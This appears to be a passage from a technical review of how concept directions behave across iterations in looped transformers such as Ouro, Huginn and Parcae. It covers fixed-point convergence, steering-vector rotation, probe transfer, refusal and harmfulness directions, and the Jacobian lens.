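| 2 | 0.25 | 120° | 1.30 | 30° |
| 3 | 0.125 | 180° | 1.19 | 33° |
| 4 | 0.063 | 240° | 1.14 | 32° |
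| Limit | 0 | – | 1.155 | 30° |

After three iterations, a vector written once points the opposite way at one eighth of its original size, so a monitor that reads along v would register slightly less of the concept than before the write. When the write is repeated at every iteration, the resulting vector settles at length 1.155, turned by 30 degrees. The effective dose therefore depends on both the write schedule and the number of iterations.

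In the same model, a concept's own direction can stay constant even though a vector added along it can turn away. Suppose the concept displaces the fixed point by d* = (1, 0). The difference between prompts with and without the concept is then (1, 0) at every late iteration, but a copy of (1, 0) added once by hand still changes as shown in the table. Holding the displacement at d* requires adding (I − J)d* at every iteration. This vector has length 0.87 and points 30 degrees away from d*, opposite to the direction of rotation. It equals BΔe, which the prompt itself supplies.

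A repeated write can also turn when J contains no rotation, because it builds up more in dimensions that keep more of their previous state. *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers* (Buehlmaier, 2026) gives a one-dimensional example in which adding 2 at every iteration leads to 4 if the loop keeps half of its previous state and to 20 if it keeps nine tenths. If a loop has two dimensions and keeps nine tenths of the first and half of the second, a repeated write of (2, 2) settles at (20, 4), and its angle from the first axis falls from 45 degrees to about 11 degrees.

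Even when the spectral radius is below 1, a vector can grow before it shrinks. Buehlmaier's example is the matrix with rows (0.9, 5) and (0, 0.9), both of whose eigenvalues are 0.9. It sends (0, 1) to (5, 0.9), which is about five times as long and turned by 80 degrees. The vector peaks at about 19 times its original length after nine or ten iterations and takes 55 to become shorter than it started. Buehlmaier found the same pattern of short-term growth and long-term decay in small Parcae-style models. In the models that faded all dimensions at the same rate, every confirmed fixed point had a Jacobian that could lengthen some vector in one iteration, despite a spectral radius below 1. The trained models had at most 32 dimensions, so the size of the effect in Huginn or Parcae is unknown.

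A single large write can have a permanent effect, even though the linear formula predicts that the effect fades. For example, the function h → 2 tanh(h) has stable fixed points at about −1.9 and +1.9. If the state starts at −1.9, the effect of adding 1 fades, but adding 2 carries the state past zero, and it then settles at +1.9. The formula also does not apply when there is no fixed point to start from. *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* notes that if the spectral radius at a fixed point is above 1, states practically never reach it. At exactly 1, states that do converge approach it more slowly than exponentially.

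Li ran an experiment on a trained model that resembles a repeated write. Storing the weights of a recurrent Llama at 4-bit precision made the block's output slightly wrong at every iteration. Li started the original and quantised models from the same state, taken after 32 iterations, ran both for 32 more, and measured the distance between their states. The distance came within 1% of its final value after four iterations and then stayed bounded, which fits a displaced fixed point. Even so, with the coarser of two quantisation methods, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was zero. The comparison with a repeated write is loose because quantisation also changes J and the error is not a concept vector, but the experiment shows that a model of this kind can quickly reach a new steady state under a constant disturbance.

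### Which models reach a fixed point

Blayney and colleagues tested the premise of the convergence argument on 256 GSM8K questions with their solutions. They ran Ouro-1.4B, Huginn, the retrofitted Llama and the 770-million-parameter Parcae for 128 iterations and used the state at iteration 128 as a stand-in for the fixed point. They measured how far each layer's state at earlier iterations was from this stand-in. The distance fell rapidly in every model except Ouro, whose states kept drifting.

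Even in Ouro, the steps between successive iterations became small. This is compatible with drifting, because small steps can add up. For example, steps of length 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on shrink towards zero, but if they all point the same way, steps 65 to 128 together still cover a distance of 0.69. Measuring only the change between neighbouring iterations would therefore have made Ouro look settled.

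The drift over 128 iterations means the convergence argument can't be used for Ouro, but it is much weaker evidence about the four iterations Ouro was trained for. Within those four, a direction could still be nearly constant for another reason, such as the shared weights or loop-end supervision.

Blayney and colleagues also prove that attention patterns settle along with the state. Between two iterations, a layer's attention pattern changes by at most a constant times the change in the layer's input, where the constant depends on the query and key weights and on the size of the input. The attention pattern helps determine J, so once the state and the attention pattern are steady, an added vector passes through nearly the same linear map at every iteration.

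Tests on 12-layer models with random weights examined which design choices produce convergence. They compared the normalisation schemes of Huginn, Ouro and the retrofitted models, each with and without input injection. The states settled under most schemes with injection, but no configuration was stable without it. Ouro's scheme was unstable even with injection, so adding injection to Ouro might not be enough to make it converge. Convergence was also less reliable in deeper blocks. With 16 layers, some of the randomly initialised models that normalised only the input to each sublayer oscillated. Because the models were untrained, the tests separate the effect of architecture from that of learning but don't show what training would do.

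Part of the effect of injection comes from the matrix that carries the old state into the next iteration. If one separates the linear part of the update from everything else,

h(t+1) = A h(t) + B′e + nonlinear terms,

then A is the identity without injection, with a spectral radius of exactly 1. With injection, A is half of the learned matrix that combines the state with e. Blayney and colleagues prove that common random initialisations give it a spectral radius below 1 in high dimensions (about 0.8 for the widely used Xavier scheme). After training, they measured 0.24 in Huginn, and 0.45 and 0.52 in retrofitted versions of TinyLlama and OLMo-2, close to the 0.48 in the retrofitted Llama.

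These numbers describe A, but what happens to an added vector depends on J, which also includes the block's layers. Blayney and colleagues point out that the linear analysis doesn't hold for Huginn, because Huginn normalises its state. Li measured J in Huginn at the state after 32 iterations. Its spectral radius averaged 1.064 over 30 prompts, more than four times the value for A, and exceeded 1 on nine of them. The other 21 values were at most 1, so those nine must average at least 1.21.

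This result is hard to reconcile with Huginn's rapid convergence, because some small disturbances grow near a fixed point where J has a spectral radius above 1. The states for those nine prompts may have been close to a fixed point without reaching it, and J may be different at the fixed point itself. Until someone measures J along the whole run, the formula for a repeated write is safer to use for the retrofitted models and Parcae than for Huginn.

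Convergence also affects how a model behaves beyond its trained number of iterations. The retrofitted Llama's attention behaviour stayed the same however long Blayney and colleagues ran it, while Ouro's moved away from its trained pattern. Earlier evaluations had found that extra iterations harm Ouro but leave Huginn's performance constant or improve it. Because these models differ in many ways, Blayney and colleagues also trained 140-million-parameter Parcae models in which a single number ρ replaced A, using up to 16 iterations in training and up to 128 in testing. With ρ = 1, the state kept growing and predictions got worse beyond the trained range, while with ρ = 0.25 both remained steady. This is the best available evidence that stability itself makes extra iterations safe, but the experiments measured attention and prediction quality and did not test concept directions.

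### A steady direction in a growing state

Cosine similarity ignores length, so a state can appear to converge when it hasn't. Blayney and colleagues found high cosine similarity between early and late states in untrained models that had no injection and normalised only sublayer inputs. The state never settled in these models because its norm kept growing, and each layer's new contribution became tiny by comparison.

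A model's state can keep almost the same direction from one iteration to the next while a concept's direction within it turns sharply. For example, suppose the state after t iterations is t·u + w(t), where u is a fixed unit vector and w(t), which represents the concept, is a unit vector perpendicular to u that turns by 90 degrees at every iteration. The states after 10 and 11 iterations have a cosine similarity of 0.991, although the concept's directions in them are perpendicular.

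Kolokolov (2026), in *Loop-Count Schedules in Looped Transformers*, argues that direction is a better guide than norm to whether a state has settled. In models that normalise the input to each sublayer, the layers and the output head receive only the direction of the state, so their input stays the same if the state grows without turning. Kolokolov trained small models of 46 to 110 million parameters without input injection. Unlike Ouro, these models repeat each layer several times before moving on to the next. Some always used two passes in training, and others used a random number from two to four. The table gives results for the six-layer versions, with Kolokolov's cosine distances converted to angles. The relative step is the length of the change in the state divided by the length of the state before the pass.

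| | Pass 2 | Pass 3 | Pass 4 | Pass 5 | Pass 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn, trained with 2 passes | 11° | 8° | 6° | 5° | 4° |
| Turn, trained with 2 to 4 | 11° | 7° | 6° | 5° | 4° |
| Relative step, trained with 2 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Relative step, trained with 2 to 4 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Loss when run for this many passes, trained with 2 | 2.92 | 3.01 | 3.14 | – | 3.75 |
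| Loss when run for this many passes, trained with 2 to 4 | 2.93 | 2.91 | 2.91 | 2.92 | 2.93 |

In the model trained with two passes, the norm grows by about 9% per pass. This growth accounts for more than half of the squared relative step at pass 6, which is why that measure falls so slowly. The direction turns less and less, so Kolokolov concludes that the loop converges. The loss still rises sharply, which Kolokolov attributes to the direction settling on a state for which the output head was never trained.

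In the model trained with two to four passes, the direction turns by almost the same angles and the loss stays nearly flat. How quickly the direction settles therefore doesn't show whether the later states are good. The small angles can also add up. If all the turns from pass 3 to pass 6 lay in one plane, they would total about 24 degrees, although no two consecutive states differ by more than 8 degrees.

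Buehlmaier found a similar mismatch in a small model trained at a fixed depth to copy information over several steps. Training made the model's fixed point more stable, but the model answered correctly only within a few iterations of the trained depth and lost the answer as its state settled. A concept direction measured at such a fixed point would be constant, but the information needed for the answer would be gone.

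Kolokolov's argument and the warning from Blayney and colleagues are compatible. Layers that normalise their input respond only to the direction of the whole state, but a concept is usually a small part of that state. If the concept's displacement keeps its length while the state grows by 9% per pass, its share of the normalised input halves in eight passes. The share of an added vector of fixed length shrinks at the same rate. A test of concept directions therefore has to track the difference in state between prompts with and without the concept, and the length of that difference relative to the state.

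### Orbits and drifts in Huginn

Some token states in Huginn do not settle at a fixed point. Geiping and colleagues plotted the paths of individual tokens along the main directions of variation and found that some formed loops, such as the path of the token "3" in a question about a three-egg omelette. They often saw loops on words such as "makes" and "thinks", which determine the structure of the response. Other tokens, such as "wrong" in one prompt, drifted steadily in one direction, which they suggest the model could use to count its iterations. The same loops, drifts and fixed points appeared from different random starting states, so they are unlikely to be left over from the initial noise. Li's measurements also suggest that the starting state has little effect, since two Huginn runs with different noise made the same top prediction at 98.9% of token positions.

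Blayney and colleagues looked for orbits and drifts in every token of the GSM8K test questions, using 128 iterations. Without a system prompt, about 0.02% of Huginn's tokens did not reach a fixed point. With the long system prompt from the original plots, which describes Huginn as a thoughtful assistant, the share rose to 0.14%, and 2.8% of questions contained at least one such token. The share in the retrofitted Llama rounded to zero. Blayney and colleagues chose the thresholds by eye and warn that the exact percentages depend on them, but orbits and drifts were rare at every setting they tried.

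These counts could miss a concept whose direction turns. The method classes a token as settled if its cosine similarity with the final state is at least 0.95 in 90% of iterations, which allows an angle of up to 18 degrees. A component 15% as long as the steady part of the state could rotate in full circles without exceeding that angle.

A concept direction would turn only if the states' movement depended on the concept, so an orbit alone does not show that the direction turns. Geiping et al. and Blayney et al. followed single states, whereas a concept direction is the difference between the average state with the concept and the average state without it. If both groups of states move round the same loop in step, subtracting the averages cancels the movement and the direction stays constant. A drift that depends only on the iteration number, and is the same for every prompt, also cancels.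 It would make a fixed probe threshold inaccurate but would not change the direction. Neither team tested whether the movement depends on the concept.

### A rotation built into the loop

Zemtsov, Klepach and colleagues (2026), in *Rotate the Loop*, propose a design that turns the state on purpose. In Parcae, the matrix that carries the old state forward multiplies each dimension by its own factor between 0 and 1, which they argue makes information from earlier iterations hard to tell apart. With factors of 0.9 and 0.5, for example, the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) start out perpendicular, but after five iterations the angle between them is only 6 degrees because the second dimension has nearly vanished.

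Their alternative arranges the dimensions in pairs and rotates each pair by its own learned angle at every iteration. The pairs belong to a few groups, and all dimensions in a group shrink by the same factor. Within a group, perpendicular vectors therefore stay perpendicular. A vector confined to one pair turns by the same amount each time, so the angle between its directions at any two iterations depends only on how many iterations separate them.

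Zemtsov and colleagues tested the design by having models compute the product of 128 permutations. With 32 iterations, accuracy rose from 69% for Parcae's original matrix to 89% for the version with two groups. Equal shrinkage without rotation reached 81%, so rotation contributed the smaller part of the gain. With four or eight groups, the rotating version did worse than the original. In language models of 60 to 370 million parameters, two groups lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by about 17% at 48 iterations. With one iteration, the two designs performed almost the same, as expected if the benefit comes from repeating the matrix.

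Here an added vector is certain to rotate in one part of each iteration, but the nonlinear block acts on it immediately afterwards and may reinforce or undo the turn. Zemtsov and colleagues measured the trained matrix's geometry and the models' performance, but did not follow any concept direction through the whole loop. Even if the block left the rotation intact, the convergence argument would still apply to a concept in the prompt. Its direction would settle because the injected input would push the state at every iteration, as in the 60-degree example, while a vector added once would keep turning as it faded.

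## Reading one concept at every iteration

Convergence implies a constant direction only once the states have settled, so researchers have to measure the direction in the early iterations of any model and in every iteration of Ouro. The most direct measurement comes from Kirin, who trained separate linear probes for one target at each iteration, at several layers of Ouro, and then applied each probe unchanged at the other iterations.

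### Ranking answers in Ouro

The target concept is the quality of a finished answer. Kirin took groups of candidate answers to the same question from public datasets in five domains: alignment, reasoning, mathematics, coding and logic. Each domain had 250 groups for training, 60 for choosing settings and 120 for testing. The model was Ouro-RLTT, which Williams and Tureci made by training Ouro-2.6B-Thinking further with a reinforcement-learning method that rewards the path of the hidden state across iterations.

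For every candidate, Kirin averaged the hidden states over all tokens. The probe compares two candidates, A and B, with the score

s(A, B) = w · (h_A − h_B),

where a positive score ranks A higher. This form removes two of the effects that can make a moved probe fail. If every state shifts by the same vector between iterations, the shift cancels in h_A − h_B. If every state grows by the same factor, the ranking stays the same.

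Accuracy is the share of test groups in which the top-ranked candidate is one of the best, and guessing would give 0.28. The probes at layers 8, 16 and 24 scored only 0.40 to 0.43 at iteration 1, and most of the improvement came at iteration 2, when they scored 0.56 to 0.58. By iteration 3, layers 8 and 16 reached 0.63 and 0.61, about the same as the last layers at iteration 4 (0.64 at layer 36 and 0.61 at layer 47).

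A probe trained at any one of iterations 2, 3 and 4 worked at the other two with no measurable loss in performance. The probes from iterations 3 and 4 also point in similar directions, with cosines of 0.82 at layer 8, 0.96 at layer 16 and 0.92 at layer 24. For this target, a single vector per layer would work for all three later iterations.

Iteration 1 behaves differently from the other iterations. Kirin reports each move as a difference in accuracy from the probe trained at the target iteration, and the table gives the accuracies calculated from these differences.

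| Layer | Iteration 1, own probe | Iteration 1, probe from iteration 4 | Iteration 4, own probe | Iteration 4, probe from iteration 1 | Cosine between the probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| 16 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| 24 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.54 |

When applied at iteration 4, probes from iteration 1 score 0.11 to 0.21 lower than the local probes. When applied at iteration 1, probes from iteration 4 score about the same as the local probes at layers 16 and 24, and 0.045 lower at layer 8.

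The third version of Kirin's paper included only the forward moves and concluded that iteration 1 stores answer quality in different coordinates. The fourth version, dated November 2026, adds the backward moves and withdraws that conclusion. It proposes that all four iterations largely share one direction, but that the signal is weak at iteration 1, so a probe trained there gives a noisy estimate of that direction.

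### A weak signal or a different direction

The results at layers 16 and 24 mostly fit this explanation. A noisy estimate of a shared direction should become more accurate as the signal gets stronger, and the iteration-1 probes improved when Kirin moved them to iteration 4, from 0.43 to 0.49 at layer 16 and from 0.42 to 0.50 at layer 24. The signal also got stronger at layer 8, where the local probes improved from 0.40 to 0.61, but the iteration-1 probe scored 0.40 at both iterations.

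If noise were the whole explanation, a well-estimated probe from iteration 4 should also beat the local probe at iteration 1, as it did by 8 points in the earlier example with 1,024 prompts per group. But Kirin found no clear advantage at any layer. This may be partly because Kirin chose each probe's settings for accuracy at its own iteration, which favours the local probe.

Kirin's alternative explanations could also account for the shortfall. A change in covariance is plausible, since Li found that a single direction dominates the input to one early MLP matrix in the first iteration of Ouro-1.4B. The probes were also trained for only 60 steps on unnormalised states, and that training may fit one iteration better than another. Finally, a local probe can use any signal that exists only at iteration 1, which a probe from iteration 4 would miss.

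The control experiment makes the results at iteration 1 harder to interpret. Probes trained on shuffled labels should score at chance, but the four that Kirin trained scored 0.33 to 0.42, and Kirin has not found out why. At layer 8, the control probes scored 0.35 at iteration 1 and 0.42 at iteration 4. The moved probes scored 0.36 and 0.40 there, so neither clearly beat the control probes.

The controls also weaken one of Kirin's arguments for a shared direction at layers 16 and 24. The probes from iteration 4 scored 0.41 and 0.43 at iteration 1, and Kirin reasons that a probe pointing in an unrelated direction would fall to chance, 0.12 to 0.15 lower. If unrelated probes can score 0.42, these scores are weaker evidence for a shared direction. However, Kirin ran no control at these two positions, and each of the four existing controls is a single fit. The evidence from moving a probe forward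 at layer 24 is more convincing, because the iteration-1 probe scored 0.50 at iteration 4 and the control scored 0.33.

Training repeat probes on separate data could help to show whether the direction changes between iterations or the probe estimates are just noisy. Suppose two iteration-4 probes had a cosine of 0.9. If the direction were constant and the errors independent, the cosines in the table would imply a cosine between two iteration-1 probes of about 0.08 at layer 8 and 0.34 at layer 16. Higher cosines between the iteration-1 probes would mean that the direction changes.

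Until someone runs that test, the evidence for a shared direction is good from iteration 2 onwards and moderate for layers 16 and 24 at iteration 1. At layer 8, the first iteration may well use a different direction.

Early-layer accuracy also rose in the base and Thinking versions of Ouro-2.6B and in Ouro-1.4B, where it started at 0.40 to 0.47 and reached 0.59 to 0.64 by iterations 3 and 4. At the earliest layer, probes from iteration 1 lost 0.18 to 0.25 in accuracy when applied at iteration 4. Kirin did not run the backward moves on these models. On the other two 2.6B models, probes trained on Ouro-RLTT scored within 0.028 of probes trained on those models, so the extra reinforcement learning did not create the direction.

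It is less clear which concept the direction represents. In a test on 16 questions, the ranking probes did no better than chance at predicting which of the model's own answers were correct. The direction may partly reflect how the datasets were made, because many of the wrong answers in coding and mathematics are corrupted copies of correct ones. Answer length doesn't explain the result, since choosing the longest answer scores 0.26 and choosing the shortest scores 0.23.

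All these measurements come from one researcher and one probing target, and the work has needed several corrections. An earlier paper on the same model and earlier versions of this one allowed candidates from the same source item into both the training and test data. One probe had also learned to favour the first answer, because Kirin always tested it with the better answer first. The current version splits the data by question and uses a scoring formula that cannot favour a position. These changes remove the known errors, but other researchers cannot fully repeat the main experiment because Ouro-RLTT's weights are not public.

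### Reading a past token from another iteration

An experiment by Zhu and colleagues independently supports the split between the first iteration and the later ones. When a transformer generates text, it stores key and value vectors for each past token, which attention uses to read that token. Ouro normally stores a separate set for each of its four iterations. To save memory, Zhu and colleagues kept only one set during generation, so every iteration had to read the same vectors.

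| Stored keys and values | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| All four iterations | 78.9 | 82.4 |
| Iteration 4 only | 78.9 | 80.4 |
| Average of the four | 78.7 | 78.5 |
| Iteration 1 only | 18.7 | 8.4 |

The early iterations can use vectors from iteration 4 with almost no loss, which suggests that much of the information attention uses has a compatible format across iterations. This is stronger than probe evidence in one respect, because the model itself uses the vectors. The collapse with vectors from iteration 1, like Kirin's asymmetry, could mean either that the information isn't there yet or that it has a different form.

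The compatibility has limits, since accuracy on GSM8K fell by more than 10 points when Zhu and colleagues shared keys and values while the model was processing the prompt. The experiment also replaced everything that attention reads from the generated tokens, so it cannot show whether any particular concept keeps its direction.

### Huginn's early iterations

Kirin repeated the ranking experiment on Huginn, reading the state after the last layer of the repeated block. Accuracy was 0.33 at iteration 1, stayed between 0.30 and 0.36 until iteration 4, and reached 0.44 at iteration 8. The probe from iteration 1 worked as well as the local probes up to iteration 4, but accuracy had hardly improved by then. At iteration 8, the iteration 1 probe scored 0.093 lower than the local probe.

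This resembles the forward half of the Ouro result. Kirin reports no backward moves for Huginn, so a weak signal and a changed direction are equally possible. The accuracy of 0.33 at iteration 1 is within the range of the shuffled-label controls from Ouro. Huginn averaged 32 iterations in training, but Kirin read only the first eight, which leaves out most of those where the convergence argument would predict a stable direction.

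Other targets may become readable at a different pace. Rahbar (2026), in *The Ignition Index*, reports that probes for grammatical properties improve abruptly over Huginn's iterations. However, the steepest fit is at the method's upper limit, and there was no shuffled-label control for Huginn.

The choice of layer within the block matters a lot in Huginn. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave the model 100 arithmetic questions such as (9 + 8) × 2 and told it to reply with only the answer. They ran 16 iterations and decoded the state after every layer in two ways. The logit lens applies the final normalisation and output head directly to the state, while the coda lens runs the state through the two coda layers first.

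After the first three layers of the block, many of the logit lens's top five tokens were numbers or minus signs, as one would expect for arithmetic. After the fourth layer, almost none were, and the list included words such as "friendships" and "impulse". With the coda lens, hardly any of the top tokens were numeric after the first two layers, where they included words such as "answer", but almost all were numeric after the fourth. The two lenses could therefore give contradictory readings of the same hidden state.

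This is evidence against a single code shared by all four layers, but each layer could still use a constant code of its own. The alternation repeats in every iteration, and both lenses use the same weights throughout. The fixed output head keeps decoding numbers after the third layer, which suggests that this layer represents them in a similar way each time. Lu and colleagues suggest that the fourth layer differs because its output has to serve both the coda and the first layer of the next iteration. At a cyclic fixed point, each layer can have its own constant direction. A probe trained after the fourth layer of Huginn may therefore fail one layer later but work again after the fourth layer of the next iteration.

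### Content that changes between iterations

Even if a model encodes a concept the same way at every iteration, the readings can change, because the model's answer can change between iterations. Zhu and colleagues studied this in Ouro-1.4B with the Quora Question Pairs dataset, where the task is to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. For each of iterations 2 to 4, they trained probes at every layer up to the end of that iteration to predict the answer the model would give at that point.

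The probes improved quickly within an iteration, then lost part of their accuracy at the start of the next. The state at the end of one iteration did not reliably predict the answer after the following one. The answers after iterations 2 and 3 agreed on 551 of 1,000 question pairs, and those after iterations 2 and 4 agreed on 361.

With two possible answers, 361 is fewer than the 500 expected from coin flips. A change in the model's default answer could cause this, such as from mostly "yes" at iteration 2 to mostly "no" at iteration 4. A probe that correctly read "the model will answer yes" at iteration 2 would then fail to predict the final answer, even if the direction for "yes" had not moved. Because Zhu and colleagues trained new probes at each layer and changed the label with each iteration, their results show that the content changes, but not whether its direction does.

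From iteration 4 onwards, the answers barely changed from one iteration to the next. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the answers may be approaching a fixed point, or that the model never learned to use iterations beyond the four it had in training. Blayney and colleagues found that Ouro's hidden states keep drifting at this stage, so the answers can stay the same while the states change.

In the pointer-following task, the content changes in known steps. Sesodia and colleagues measured when each node became decodable by subtracting the accuracy of probes trained on shuffled labels from that of their layer-by-layer probes. In a two-layer model with 16 iterations, about one new node became decodable per iteration in two of the three training runs they examined. The model finished an eight-step path by iteration 12, and no further nodes appeared after that.

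By contrast, in an ordinary 32-layer transformer that had learned the task, no node beyond the start of a four-step path was decodable in the first 25 layers, and then all four became decodable between layers 26 and 30. When Sesodia and colleagues also trained the ordinary model to predict the next token at three intermediate layers, its nodes also became decodable gradually. Ouro receives similar training at the end of each iteration, so both this supervision and its shared weights could encourage content to advance step by step.

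Sesodia and colleagues tested whether the looped model uses these states. They replaced the state at the answer position with one from a prompt that had the same arrows but a different starting node, then let the remaining iterations run. In two of three training runs of a four-layer model with eight iterations, the model always gave the other prompt's answer if the swap came after iteration 2 or later. In the third run, this happened only from iteration 6 onward. The swap copied the whole state between matching iterations, so it shows that the model relies on the state but doesn't test whether a direction works at a different iteration.

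Lu and colleagues looked for a similar step-by-step advance in Huginn's arithmetic. In 67 questions that the model answered correctly, they tracked the intermediate result and the final result, for example 6 and 7 in 2 × 3 + 1. Both became prominent quickly in the early iterations, and the final result was usually more prominent, whereas the intermediate result should have come first if Huginn worked through the steps one per stage. Their order often reversed around iteration 6. Lu and colleagues suggest that the model may be re-evaluating the final result based on the intermediate one, but they did not test this.

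Sesodia and colleagues offer two reasons for the difference. Lu and colleagues decoded states with the model's own output layers, and in the small models this method showed every step less reliably than trained probes did. Huginn was also trained with a random number of iterations, which may make it less likely to perform a particular step at a particular iteration. Either reason would explain why Lu and colleagues found no clear sequence, but neither shows that Huginn has one.

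### When more iterations make a concept harder to read

*Loop as a Bridge* reports that probe accuracy in Ouro falls slowly on two targets other than Kirin's: whether a reply is safe and whether a solution to a mathematics problem is correct. Kirin's rising accuracy is therefore not a general rule for Ouro. The experiment ran the 1.4B and 2.6B models and their reasoning versions for one to eight iterations each. The probes read a layer at 80% of the block's depth and had 16,000 training examples per target.

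When asked in words, the models generally judged the same material better with more iterations. This narrowed the gap between what a probe could read and what the model could state, but the gap also narrowed partly because the probes got worse. More iterations seem to help Ouro express a judgement without making the underlying information easier to separate linearly.

The two studies' results may differ because they read different layers. Kirin found gains in layers 8, 16 and 24 of 48, and the iteration-by-iteration comparison did not include later layers before iteration 4. A layer at 80% depth would be about layer 38. Early layers could gain from starting each iteration with a more processed state, while late layers lose some detail. The targets also differ. A single pass may be enough to recognise an unsafe reply, but ranking several plausible answers may take more computation.

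*Loop as a Bridge* gives no evidence that the safety or correctness direction rotates, because its comparison uses new probes for each number of iterations. Falling accuracy could equally come from a weaker signal along the same direction.

### Harmful requests and refusal

Zhu and colleagues examined harmfulness, a concept closely related to refusal. They gave Ouro-1.4B 100 harmful and 100 harmless questions, all beginning with "How to", and plotted the final prompt token's top-layer state along the main directions of variation. With more iterations, the two groups separated more clearly and the model's replies became safer. Most questions that drew unsafe replies lay near the boundary between the groups.

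Better separation is consistent with a signal that grows stronger, as in Kirin's ranking task. But the harmfulness direction could still change, because the groups could move apart along a different line at each iteration, and Zhu and colleagues did not compare the directions. In an informal measurement of refusal directions in Ouro, those from the first iteration reportedly agreed only partly with later ones, while those from later iterations agreed closely with each other.

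## Carrying a concept from one iteration to the next

Kirin found that probes trained at iterations 2 and 3 of Ouro also work at iteration 4. One direction can therefore indicate the same concept in several iterations, but this doesn't show how the concept gets from one iteration to the next. The block might carry the vector forward, turning the part of the state that represents the concept in iteration 2 into the part that represents it in iteration 3. Or the vector might disappear at the boundary, and the next iteration might compute the concept again, in a similar direction because the weights are the same. Wang and Reid investigated this in Ouro-2.6B and Huginn by measuring how a small change in the state at one virtual layer affects the state at a later one.

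### The Jacobian lens

A Jacobian gives the effect of a very small change at one layer on the state at a later one, and every prompt has its own Jacobian. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, averaged these matrices to get one map per layer, which they called the Jacobian lens:

J_v = E[∂h_t / ∂h_v].

Here h_v is the state at the source layer, h_t is the state at the target layer, and E is the average over prompts and token positions. Gurnee and colleagues used the last layer as the target and 1,000 prompts, and counted effects on later tokens as well as on the token itself. They averaged because a single prompt's Jacobian mixes a vector's general tendency to make the model say a certain word with how the model uses the vector in that prompt. The average keeps mainly the general tendency.

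To read a state, one multiplies it by J_v, applies the model's final normalisation and output head, and ranks the words by score. The logit lens omits J_v, which in effect assumes that all layers use the same coordinates. The tuned lens trains a linear map for each layer to reproduce the model's output. Gurnee and colleagues found that it tends to give the final answer while the model is still processing an intermediate concept.

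The lens direction for a word is J_vᵀu, where u is the output head's vector for that word. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) shows that a small step in this direction raises the word's score the most on average across contexts. Suppose the score's gradient is (3, 1) in one prompt and (1, −1) in another. The average is (2, 0), so the lens direction points along the first axis, which is best on average but not for either prompt alone.

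Averaging also determines which vectors the lens can detect. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian et al., 2026) shows that the length of a unit vector after the averaged map is the product of the average size of the response to it, the consistency of that response across later tokens, and its consistency across prompts. A vector with a response of size 10 but both consistencies at 0.1 ends up with length 0.1, which is shorter than the 0.81 of a vector with a response of size 1 and both consistencies at 0.9. The lens can therefore miss a concept that strongly affects the output if the effect depends on the context.

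### Unrolling the loop

To apply the lens to a looped model, Wang and Reid unroll the loop into its virtual layers. They run a prompt, record the state at each layer, and compute the derivative of the target state with respect to each recorded state. They average these derivatives over 1,000 Wikipedia passages of 128 tokens, leaving out the first 16 positions.

The Jacobian across several iterations is a product of one factor per iteration, each computed from the same weights but at a different state. For example, if a block squares its input, a starting state of 1.5 becomes 2.25 after one iteration and about 5.06 after two. The derivative of a square is twice the input, so the first iteration contributes a factor of 3 and the second a factor of 4.5. The Jacobian across both iterations is their product, 13.5.

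Some errors in this procedure produce no warning. If a researcher gives Huginn's code only a total number of iterations, it runs the whole loop without tracking gradients, and every Jacobian through the loop comes out as zero. Huginn also draws new starting noise on each pass, so Wang and Reid fixed the random seed to avoid averaging over different computations.

Wang and Reid first used the final state as the target for every source, as one would for an ordinary transformer, but this worked for neither model. In Ouro, the lens showed only punctuation throughout the first three iterations. In Huginn, it gave reliable readings only for about the last two iterations. They therefore computed separate lenses, each with the end of one iteration as its target. They did this for all four iterations in Ouro, and in Huginn they started with iterations 4, 8, 12 and 16 and later added the rest. With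 the new targets, the lens showed meaningful concepts in Ouro from the second iteration on.

Distance causes part of the problem, because the Jacobians of different prompts differ more as the source gets further from the target, and so cancel more in the average. On a scale where the identity map has size 1, Ouro's averaged map has size 1.24 one layer before the target and 0.13 to 0.3 from more than an iteration away. Qwen3.6-27B, an ordinary 64-layer transformer that Wang and Reid used for comparison, shows the same decline. At a distance of 39 layers, its averaged map has size 0.46, and the map's top word matches the model's output only 2% of the time. Some individual concepts still get through at that distance because their effects are similar across prompts.

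### One layer, two targets

Wang and Reid compared their maps by cosine similarity, treating the entries of each matrix as one long vector.

| Maps compared | Cosine |
|---|---|
| Ouro, to the final output, from the same physical layer in different iterations | 0.676 |
| Ouro, to the final output, all pairs of layers | 0.711 |
| Ouro, to the end of each iteration, from the same distance | 0.885 |
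| Ouro, to the end of each iteration, from different distances | 0.716 |
| Ouro, random pairs | 0.555 |
| Huginn, to the ends of iterations 8 and 12, from the same distance | 0.9991 |
| Huginn, the same but one iteration out of step | 0.43 |

When all the maps lead to the final output, maps from the same physical layer are no more alike than others (a similarity of 0.676, against 0.711). The small gap doesn't show that they are less alike, because similarity falls with distance, and executions of the same layer are on average 80 virtual layers apart, compared with 64 for all pairs. Clearer evidence is that similarity falls smoothly, from 0.989 for neighbours to 0.087 for maps 190 virtual layers apart, with no rise at multiples of 48, where the same weights repeat.

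The maps from layer 20 to the end of the same iteration are largely the same across iterations. The maps from layer 20 to the final output can still differ, because they also include all the later iterations. Let A be the map from layer 20 to the end of its iteration and B the map across one full iteration, and suppose that neither changes between iterations. The maps from the four executions of layer 20 to the final output are then B³A, B²A, BA and A. If A leaves a two-dimensional state unchanged and B rotates it by 90 degrees, the maps from iterations 3 and 4 to the final output have a cosine of 0.

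These results are therefore consistent with both views of looped models in the literature. A layer's effect on the final output depends on its depth in the unrolled model, as in a deeper network, but its effect within its own iteration stays much the same, as in a program run repeatedly. Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, found similar repetition in attention heads. In eight looped models, they measured where each head in the block's last layer attends, and compared how much this changed between iterations with how much it differed between heads. The ratio of the two ranged from 0.02 in a retrofitted OLMo-2 to 0.44 in Ouro-1.4B, where 1 would mean that a head had no stable role.

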